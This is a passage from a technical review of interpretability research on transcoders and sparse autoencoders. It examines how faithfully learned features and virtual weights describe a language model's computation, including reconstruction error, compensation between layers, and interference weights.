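How strongly a model responds to changes in its latents can also depend heavily on the transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested how several open models plan poetry by trying to redirect them towards a chosen alternative, using the same procedure with different cross-layer transcoders. With one family of transcoders, the intervention multiplied the alternative's probability by $10^5$ to $10^7$, bringing it to between 0.48 and 0.85. With another, it multiplied the probability by at most 157 and never brought it above 0.000005. The results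 varied with the transcoder, not the model. A weak response therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the mechanism, and a large ratio means little if the starting probability was tiny.

### Clean inputs, propagated errors and single layers

Researchers who replace several MLPs at once have to decide what each transcoder reads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared three protocols on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters:

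- Under the clean-input protocol, every transcoder reads the stream as the original model computed it, so errors made by one transcoder don't reach the input of the next.
- Under the error-propagating protocol, every transcoder reads the modified stream. This is how the full replacement model runs.
- Under the single-layer protocol, only one MLP is replaced at a time and all the others stay original.

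The clean-input protocol needs the original network running alongside to supply the inputs, so it tests each step separately, starting from the correct state. Only the error-propagating protocol tests whether the replacement can run on its own, as a closed description should. But if each transcoder reproduced its MLP exactly, all three would give the same result.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate sets of per-layer transcoders under each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 latents active in each. Training minimised the KL divergence between the original and modified models' predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then measured how much the replacement raised the model's average prediction loss, which was 2.71 to begin with:

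| Training protocol | Increase in loss under the same protocol | Increase in loss under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean input) |
| Single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four at once) |

An increase of 3 means the model gives the correct token about a twentieth of its previous probability, on (geometric) average. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

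The paper's explanation is that the transcoders learn to compensate for one another. If the first MLP should add 1 along some direction of the stream but its transcoder adds only 0.8, a later transcoder trained on the modified stream can learn to supply the missing 0.2. The model then gives the right answer with all the transcoders in place, but if the first MLP is put back, the later transcoder still adds its 0.2 and the stream is too high by that amount in that direction. A gap between protocols therefore suggests that the transcoders have learned something other than the functions of the MLPs they replace.

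Compensation matters less if the only aim is prediction. A set of transcoders that runs well on modified streams is a usable feature-level law even if its parts correspond to nothing in the network. But it isn't the law the network itself follows, and it gives no reason to expect that changing one of its latents will have the same effect as changing the corresponding feature. The gap is also avoidable. A method by Bushnaq and colleagues that decomposes the model's weights raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols.

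Even the best matched results look weak when compared with the model's own progress during training. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27 percent of its training, and 3.02 after 8 percent. The best clean-input transcoders (2.89) therefore perform like the model somewhere between 12 and 27 percent of the way through training, and the best error-propagating ones (3.03) like the model at about 8 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result that shows the problem also occurs in a much larger model and with a sparse autoencoder. Inserting one with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute.

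Ameisen and colleagues also trained their cross-layer transcoders on clean inputs and then ran them on modified streams. However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce the output of every MLP, which leaves less room for compensation than training only on the final prediction. Loss figures from one kind of training therefore don't apply directly to the other.

### Better results on easier tests

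In some cases, errors don't build up. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied a language model with 28 layers before and after training that taught it to reason at length. They kept the MLPs of the earlier model and gave each one a transcoder that supplied only the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{before}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{after}}(x).$$

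The combined model disagreed with the later model's most likely token 9.2 percent of the time with about 10 latents active per layer and token, and 13.6 percent of the time with 0.1 active. Putting only the earlier MLPs into the later model resulted in 28.5 percent disagreement. The combined model could write coherently for thousands of tokens, and it typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the later model's gain in accuracy on reasoning tests.

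Hu and colleagues also replaced only some of the layers, such as the first few, the last few or a single one. The predictions were always closer to the later model's than when they replaced all 28 layers. Transcoders that compensate for earlier errors would have produced the opposite result, because mixing them with original layers makes the predictions worse. The training encouraged partial replacement to work by using a "bridging" loss, which feeds the stream from one model into the remaining layers of the other, in both directions and at every depth, and penalises any change in the predictions. Without this loss, the reconstruction error stayed low but the predictions under partial replacement became much worse. So whether errors build up and layers compensate for them depends at least partly on how researchers train the transcoders.

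The result doesn't show that latents can replace neurons, because all the earlier model's neurons are still there and do most of the computation. Even without any adapters, the earlier model agreed with the later one on 61 percent of tokens. Top-token agreement can be high even between quite different models because many tokens are easy to predict, so Hu and colleagues' 91 percent and the 50 percent for the 18-layer model aren't directly comparable.

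*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher figure, using transcoders for every MLP in four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The most likely token agreed in 97.3 to 98.7 percent of cases, and the average KL divergence was below 0.003. The test used 50 prompts for each of three tasks and compared one token position per prompt. If each percentage covers 150 prompts, the best and worst models differ by two prompts. The choice of token was also constrained, because the position came just after the opening of a fixed output format. In one task, the model had only four words to choose from.

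The near-perfect agreement is also hard to interpret because the circuits in the paper come from local replacement models with error terms, and the description of the agreement test doesn't say whether those terms were switched off. Leaving them on would have guaranteed near-perfect agreement. If they were off, the result would be far better than the 18-layer model's and would be worth testing on ordinary text.

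These transcoders also show how long a feature-level law can be. Each has 163,840 latents, and the smallest model has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. The encoders and decoders for that model contain about 9.4 billion weights, more than 15 times as many as the model itself. Only a few latents are active on a given token, so the account of a single prediction can still be short.

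### Why reconstruction and prediction can disagree

A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output well and still spoil the model's predictions, or reconstruct it badly and do little harm. If $e$ is the error in the output, reconstruction error is $\lVert e \rVert^2$ and counts every direction equally. The effect on the predictions depends on what later layers do with the error. For a small error, the KL divergence is approximately

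$$\tfrac12\, e^{\top} H e ,$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Suppose an MLP outputs the vector $(10, 1)$ and later layers read only the second number. A reconstruction of $(10, 0)$ has a normalised squared error of 1 percent but loses everything that matters. A reconstruction of $(0, 1)$ has an error of 99 percent and changes nothing in the predictions.

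Something like the second case happens in real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of the language model Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. This method had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. Adding more terms to the map reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. The map's training included the KL divergence, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the comparison shows that some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little influence on the model's behaviour.

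Neither reconstruction error nor KL divergence is enough to establish that the features form a closed description. A large reconstruction error may consist of activity that no later layer uses. KL divergence compares only final predictions, so it can be low even if the latents at every layer in between are wrong, provided their errors cancel out. Testing closure would require comparing the next layer's latents directly while the transcoders read a stream they had produced themselves.

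### Attention stays in place

All these replacements leave the attention layers unchanged. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, each layer has about 4.7 million weights in its MLP and 2.4 million in attention, so a perfect set of transcoders would replace two thirds of the weights inside the layers. The full replacement model still computes attention with the original matrices, while the local model uses recorded attention patterns instead of computing them.

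Freezing the patterns can remove the step that needs explaining. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph can't show this. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The paper reports many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless.

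The perturbation experiments share this limitation. They freeze attention in the original model too, so they can't detect a change that would have made the model attend to a different token. The full replacement model lets its errors affect attention, so its 50 percent agreement comes from a harder test than the local model's closer agreement one layer after a perturbation. But even 100 percent agreement would not show whether a law written in features could also determine where each token attends.

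## What do the features leave out, and does the next layer use it?

The remainder researchers can measure in a trained network is a dictionary's reconstruction error, $r = x - \hat x$, where $\hat x$ is the vector rebuilt from the latents. Like any remainder, it breaks closure only if the latents don't predict it and it affects the next layer's latents. Most experiments have measured other things, such as the error's size or its effect on the model's final predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about closure.

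### How large is the error?

Researchers usually report the share of the activations' variance that a dictionary explains, but this measure can greatly overstate the dictionary's quality. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in a middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction and came from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values are often nearly the same regardless of the text. In all other directions combined, the dictionaries left 33 percent of the variance unexplained.

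If one direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the rest is

$$\text{error}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{error}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97, which leaves 3 percent for the rest, so a total error of 0.4 percent means that about 13 percent of the rest is missing. With 64 latents active per token, the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained left between 12 and 33 percent of the rest unexplained, depending on the model.

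Some of this error is avoidable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the remaining error fell by 34 percent in Qwen, but only by 1 to 5 percent in the other models where they measured it. So massive activations distort measurements of the error, but they don't explain most of it.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation. They fitted the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ as close as possible to $r$, and wrote

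$$r = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(r - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

They used publicly available dictionaries for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the maps on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, the linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. A similar fit predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, so the activation predicts the size of the error quite reliably, even where it doesn't predict the direction.

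Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear part of the error. If a dictionary always returned 90 percent of the vector $x$, the error would be $0.1x$, which is linear and harmless. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity of 1, but Engels and colleagues found about 0.5.

They suggest instead that the linear part contains features the dictionary hasn't learned. If a missing feature's direction is almost perpendicular to all the others, a single weighted sum of the entries of $x$ can recover its contribution to the error. But latents that switch on for the wrong inputs leave an error that depends on thresholds, which a single linear map can't reproduce.

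To test this, Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary. The one trained on the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, against 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides some independent support. Dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller and less linear error on Gemma 2 9B than general-purpose ones did, as expected if the clinical dictionaries had room to learn more of the features that matter in such text.

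Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't show which part threatens closure, because the split depends on what the full activation $x$ predicts, while closure depends on what the latents predict. A missing feature produces an error that is perfectly linear in $x$, but the latents may not predict it. They can predict some nonlinear error. For one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, a linear map from the reconstruction $\hat x$ alone predicted half the variance of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead, because they defined the nonlinear error partly in terms of $\hat x$. The reason for the relationship doesn't matter for closure, though, because an error that the latents predict is harmless.

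### Do larger dictionaries remove it?

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. That works out at 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. A billion latents would still leave 19 percent if the curve held that far, but nobody has trained a dictionary near that size on this model, and the constant is an extrapolation.

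Most of the improvement from larger dictionaries comes from the linear part of the error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, as expected if growth mainly adds missing features. Larger dictionaries also reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly with dictionary size. It also fell when more latents were allowed to be active at once, so the apparent floor is partly due to the sparsity limit.

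Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues also needed a constant to fit their scaling curves, and suspected that activations contain an unstructured component resembling noise. To test how dictionaries handle noise, Gao and colleagues trained some on random Gaussian vectors. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents would reduce the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by about 16 percent for GPT-2 activations, but by only about 3 percent for the random vectors. If part of every activation were like these vectors, larger dictionaries would barely reduce the error on that part. The experiment shows that such a component could produce the constant, but not that real activations contain such a component.

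### What the error might contain

Rare features are probably among the missing ones, because a dictionary has few examples to learn them from. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. When a few features were common and most were rare, the dictionaries explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the feature directions, nearly all of them for the most frequent features. A larger dictionary might not have helped, since the dictionaries already had as many latents as there were features.

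A dictionary can also contain the right directions and still assign the wrong values to its latents. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their sum is the vector $(0.17, 0.30)$. An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction and sets negative results to zero returns 0.3, 0 and 0. These values reconstruct only $(0, 0.30)$, so the error has a quarter of the original vector's squared length.

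Better inference would remove that error, because the latent values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reproduce the vector exactly, even though they aren't the true values (adding the same amount to all three features leaves the vector unchanged). In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit for on-off features with random noise. If two directions overlap, no encoder that computes a latent from a single weighted sum can always give the correct probability that its feature is present. The encoder would also have to account for how well the other feature explains the input.

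In the Gemma dictionaries, however, the encoder seems to cause only a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions and searched for better latent values on each input, using the same number of active latents. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which a better search over a learned dictionary also did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

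Their method improves the search and the learning of the dictionary together, and corrects for the slow learning of rare features. On Gemma 2 2B, its scores for detecting and selectively editing concepts kept improving from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while standard dictionaries' scores levelled off. Some of the apparent limit on larger dictionaries may come from how researchers train them. The scores don't measure reconstruction error, though, so a dictionary could identify concepts better while leaving out just as much.

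Other parts of the error may come from information that isn't sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, which many researchers had regarded as training faults. When they removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary, it contained hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents didn't have this effect. So the dense latents reflect something in the model, such as a token's position in its sentence, which the model may need to track at every token.

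A sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from representing information that is present on almost every token, because a latent for it would be penalized almost every time. Engels and colleagues propose that activations also contain a dense component spread over too many dimensions for a few latents to capture. Sun and colleagues found dense latents, which makes this more plausible, but those latents represent information that dictionaries did capture, so we can't use them to tell how much dense information is left in the error.

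Curved features are a weaker explanation for a permanent error. Suppose a feature moves around a circle and only one latent may be active. With 12 evenly spaced directions, the worst squared error is 6.7 percent, and with 120 it is below 0.1 percent. A curved feature can use up many latents, but its error goes to zero as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues make the same point about curved features in general.

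### Does the model use the error?

As with transcoders, the size of a sparse autoencoder's error is a poor guide to how much the error matters. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Braun and colleagues that one dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another input had no effect on the model's behaviour at positions after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's predictions used only two latents for that direction.

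A small part of a vector can also have a large effect on the model's output. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers isolated part of a concept's vector by choosing directions to which the output is sensitive. This part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Exchanging it between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the researchers exchanged the much larger remainder. This shows how an error of a few percent could contain most of what later layers use, but the study didn't test what dictionaries leave out, and no independent group appears to have replicated it.

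Engels and colleagues measured the effect of both parts of the error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction, which raised the model's prediction loss, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each part recovered the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Both parts evidently affect the model's predictions, so a nonlinear error that stays constant as dictionaries grow is a practical problem as well as a statistical one.

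In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with their dictionary reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions shifted the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much, depending on the layer. This suggested that the dictionaries systematically left out what mattered most for the predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the comparison with a random direction was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction doesn't follow this pattern, so it affects the model less. They instead used the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Changes of equal length along these directions shifted the predictions about as much as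 the reconstruction error did. The match was close in layer 6 but varied a lot between layers.

The correction makes the error less mysterious, but not harmless. The difference between two real activations should consist mostly of features that are present in one and absent in the other, so a model should be sensitive to changes in that direction. If a dictionary's error has a similar effect, the model is using the information in that error.

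Lee and Heimersheim's results for end-to-end dictionaries show that a large error can also be nearly harmless. These dictionaries learn to preserve the model's predictions, and one variant also learns to preserve the activations of later layers. Both versions have large reconstruction errors. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in the direction of these errors, the predictions hardly changed up to a distance of about 50, and then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. So training can push much of the error into directions that hardly affect the model's predictions, at least for small changes.

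An unread direction can still affect the output through normalisation. Sun and colleagues found dense latents along directions that the model's output matrix barely reads. Removing one pair of them changed how confident the model was in its predictions, and the effect was much smaller with the normalisation factor held fixed. The model seems to use these directions to change the length of the vector, and so how much normalisation rescales its other components.

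A reconstruction can also cause damage when inserted, even if it loses no information about the text. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to a real GPT-2 activation have little effect on later layers, as if the model corrected them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from latents lack this protection. A reconstruction might therefore disturb the model because it is an unusual vector, so a rise in loss doesn't prove that the latents leave out something the next layer uses.

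### Removing the error and repairing the damage

Experiments on a specific task can better show what information the error contains. Shi and colleagues describe one in which Marks and colleagues traced how a 70-million-parameter language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But the latents accounted for most of it only when the reconstruction errors were kept as extra parts of the circuit. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

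In a preliminary follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, experimenters looked for the reason. The model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The experimenters scored its preference for the correct verb on a scale where the unmodified model gets 1 and a model with every component set to its average value gets 0. When they replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, the score fell to 0.13. When they kept the errors averaged but restored about 25 influential latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

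The experimenters suggest that the model builds the features for these latents gradually over several layers. Each layer would add part of a feature to the residual stream, but the dictionaries would detect the feature only once it was nearly complete, leaving the parts in the error until then. Averaging the errors over a few layers did only moderate damage, while averaging them over eight consecutive layers did much more, which fits this account.

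The repair is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the restored latents indicate that the subject is plural. Resetting them gives the model the answer, however that information was lost. The same result could occur if the errors contained ordinary features that the dictionaries had missed. Shi and colleagues also point out that a feature spread across layers doesn't necessarily cause an error in any one layer. A dictionary for that layer could in principle learn what the half-built feature adds to the stream.

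In the same experiment, putting errors from a sentence with a singular subject into the plural sentence shifted the model towards the singular verb. This result is harder to explain as the effect of a merely unusual vector, which would disturb the model but wouldn't push it towards a particular wrong answer. The errors must therefore contain information about the subject that later layers use.

Even this doesn't establish a closure gap, because the latents in the same layers might contain the same information as the errors. If they did, swapping the errors would still affect the verb, but knowing the errors would not improve a prediction made from the latents. The experiment didn't compare predictions of the next layer's latents with and without the errors, so it doesn't show whether the errors add information.

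## Can a feature's effects be read from the weights?

Even if the latents held all the information needed to predict the next layer, a feature-level law would still need a rule connecting them. The simplest candidate is a table that gives the strength of the direct connection between each pair of latents as one fixed number. Anyone could then look up what a latent does, whatever the text. Researchers can calculate such a table from a network and its dictionary, but nearly every entry is nonzero, and many of the large ones don't correspond to anything useful the network does.

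### How virtual weights are formed

Suppose that latent $i$ adds its activation $z_i$ times the direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and that a later latent $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. Through the stream alone, latent $i$ then contributes $z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to the input of latent $j$. The factor

$$V_{ij} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

is a virtual weight, and it is the same for every text. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues add up latent $i$'s output directions for all the layers between the two latents before taking the dot product. Connections that run through an attention head have virtual weights too, but how much they contribute on a given text also depends on where the head attends.

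The network can't set these virtual weights independently. With 100,000 latents at each end, the table has 10 billion entries, but the vectors $d_i$ and $e_j$ in a 4,096-dimensional stream contain only about 800 million numbers in total. Suppose latent 1 should excite latent $j$ and latent 2 should have no effect on it. If $e_j$ equals $d_1$, and $d_2$ has a dot product of 0.2 with $d_1$, latent 2 gets a virtual weight of 0.2 anyway. Training could make $e_j$ perpendicular to $d_2$, but not to all the other directions at once.

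The connections are therefore in superposition along with the features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this problem weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't solve it, because the network's true features also have to share the residual stream's dimensions.

### Real weights and interference weights

Olah and colleagues studied the problem in the toy model of superposition by treating its matrix $U = W^\top W$ as a table of virtual weights for a simple circuit that copies each feature to itself. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others. Their model had 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time, and 20 dimensions. If every feature keeps a weight of 1 to itself, the other 9,900 weights must have a root mean square of at least 0.2.

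When Olah and colleagues trained two copies from different random starting points, both had clearly positive weights where the circuit needed them, but the remaining weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing two language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

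Interference can be defined in two ways. The first is the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. These definitions can disagree. If a weight should be 1 but superposition has shrunk it to 0.7, the first definition gives interference of −0.3, while the second treats the whole weight as real because removing it raises the loss. The second also treats an accidental overlap as real if it happens to help, such as one through which "December" helps to predict "Christmas".

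In the copying circuit, keeping only the large weights would find most of the real ones. That doesn't work for a latent that Bricken and colleagues found for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The latent's real and interference weights overlap in size, so no size cutoff can separate them. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a more complicated circuit, where a sparse random matrix connected 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions.

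Compressed sensing can't be relied on to recover the original weights, because it assumes that the compressed weights are sums of the original ones, which isn't always true. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the circuit must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two original weights would give 4.

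### Weighting connections by what is active together

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in the 18-layer model. When they listed the strongest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to latents with no clear connection to games. Two latents that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them, but that weight has no effect on the model's behaviour.

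One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much it is used. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_j > 0)\, z_i\big]\, V_{ij} .$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}(z_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target latent is active and 0 otherwise, so connections between latents that are never active together get a value of zero. Because weak activations are often harder to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues also use a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more influence to tokens where the target is strongly active:

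$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

Ranking the game latent's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a latent for ultimate frisbee.

But the ranking can reflect the activations more than the weights. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 0.02 and an activation of 50 on every token where the target is active. Its TWERA is 1. A source with a virtual weight of 0.5 and an activation of 1 on a tenth of those tokens, and 0 on the rest, has a TWERA of 0.05. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with tiny weights and large TWERA values. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that TWERA depends on the texts used to measure the activations, so it doesn't describe the weights alone.

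Both measures also miss inhibition. They count only tokens where the target latent is active, so they leave out the tokens where the source latent has suppressed it.

Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by restricting the domain. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these latents made sense. For example, latents for particular numbers fed a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which in turn promoted answers ending in 5. These weights give a readable law, but only for addition, and the researchers needed data as well as weights to choose the latents.

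### A one-layer model written out in full

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer small enough to have all its virtual weights calculated. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons, which they described with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They left out normalisation, so that every connection is a fixed product of matrices. The model's inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, and its outputs are logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Six kinds of connection link these units:

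| Connection | Virtual weights, in millions |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 |
| Latent to logit | 17 |
| Input to logit, through attention | 84 |
| Input to latent | 21 |
| Input to latent, through attention | 84 |
| Pair of inputs, for deciding where to attend | 105 |

The tables reproduce the model's output exactly when an error term is added for whatever the transcoder misses. They therefore describe the network in terms of tokens, latents and logits, and they include the attention patterns, which most replacement models leave out. But they have about 331 million entries, more than 100 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

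One prediction shows how hard the tables are to read. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The direct connections from the input (token and position together) favour " Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training set. If training could have adjusted this weight separately, it would only have lowered it, because raising the score of a token that never comes next always increases the loss. The weight's size must come from matrices that the model also uses for other connections. This is strong evidence for interference weights in a trained language model, because the connection runs directly from a token to a logit, both of which are known exactly, so a faulty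 dictionary can't be the explanation.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits on a given token, and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Effectiveness is then

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

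which approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. The variance is zero if the weight raises all the logits equally, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has a score of about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ each time the source token occurs. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has a score of 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much. For weights that lead to latents, Turner and colleagues recalculate the latent's activation without the weight, so their measure also captures inhibition, which ERA and TWERA do not.

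Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, the same test that Olah and colleagues used in the toy model. For a weight to logit $j$, the change on one token is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the correct token}).$$

For "IN" and "utions", the second part is always zero because "utions" is never correct. The first part is negative for any positive weight, so removing the weight lowers the loss whenever it has an effect.

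The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". In this case, the connections ranked highest by effectiveness are easy to interpret, since they are all continuations in capitals, with "T" first and "E" second.

Ranking virtual weights by effectiveness works less well for some latents. One latent responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest virtual weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. The ranking moved those weights down, but left harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top. For another latent, which responds to Chinese text, the raw weights were already easy to read because the largest ones promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

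Reading one table at a time can also mislead. One latent responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from the token's position in the text, but position also affects it through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The important direct weights are negative ones from other kinds of white space, which keep the latent from responding to spaces that aren't line breaks. Attention provides the information that the text is code.

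Across the whole model, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many at the extremes of effectiveness. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Below that top range, a weight's effectiveness didn't indicate whether it was helpful or harmful.

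### How short can the table be?

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share of weights kept | Number kept, in millions | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

For comparison, the full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing 70 percent of the weights therefore loses about 0.2 percent of that improvement, and removing 85 percent loses about 1.4 percent. Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results. But even 15 percent of the table is about 17 times the size of the original model, and cutting it to 1 percent, roughly the model's own size, made the predictions much worse.

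A better ranking would probably not shorten the table much, because so many of the weights help. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, 12.7 percent had no effect, and about 40 percent were harmful on average. Some of the 47.6 percent may only look helpful, since random measurement error would make about half of the weights with almost no effect appear so. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful, far more than random error would produce.

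But most of the benefit comes from a small share of the weights. Keeping the most helpful 2.43 percent of the table would preserve an estimated 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 percent would preserve 99 percent. Even 2.43 percent is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the model, but a description of that length might be acceptable if each weight were easy to understand.

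These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they can be wrong when many are removed together. If either of two connections is enough to produce the right answer, each looks useless when removed alone, but removing both ruins the prediction. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, instead learn a ranking by switching off many components at once, with the number varying at random during training. They haven't shown that this would shorten Turner and colleagues' table, and Turner and colleagues doubt that any ranking would do much better than theirs.

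The scores also leave the transcoder's error term in place, so they don't show how well the remaining weights would predict without it.

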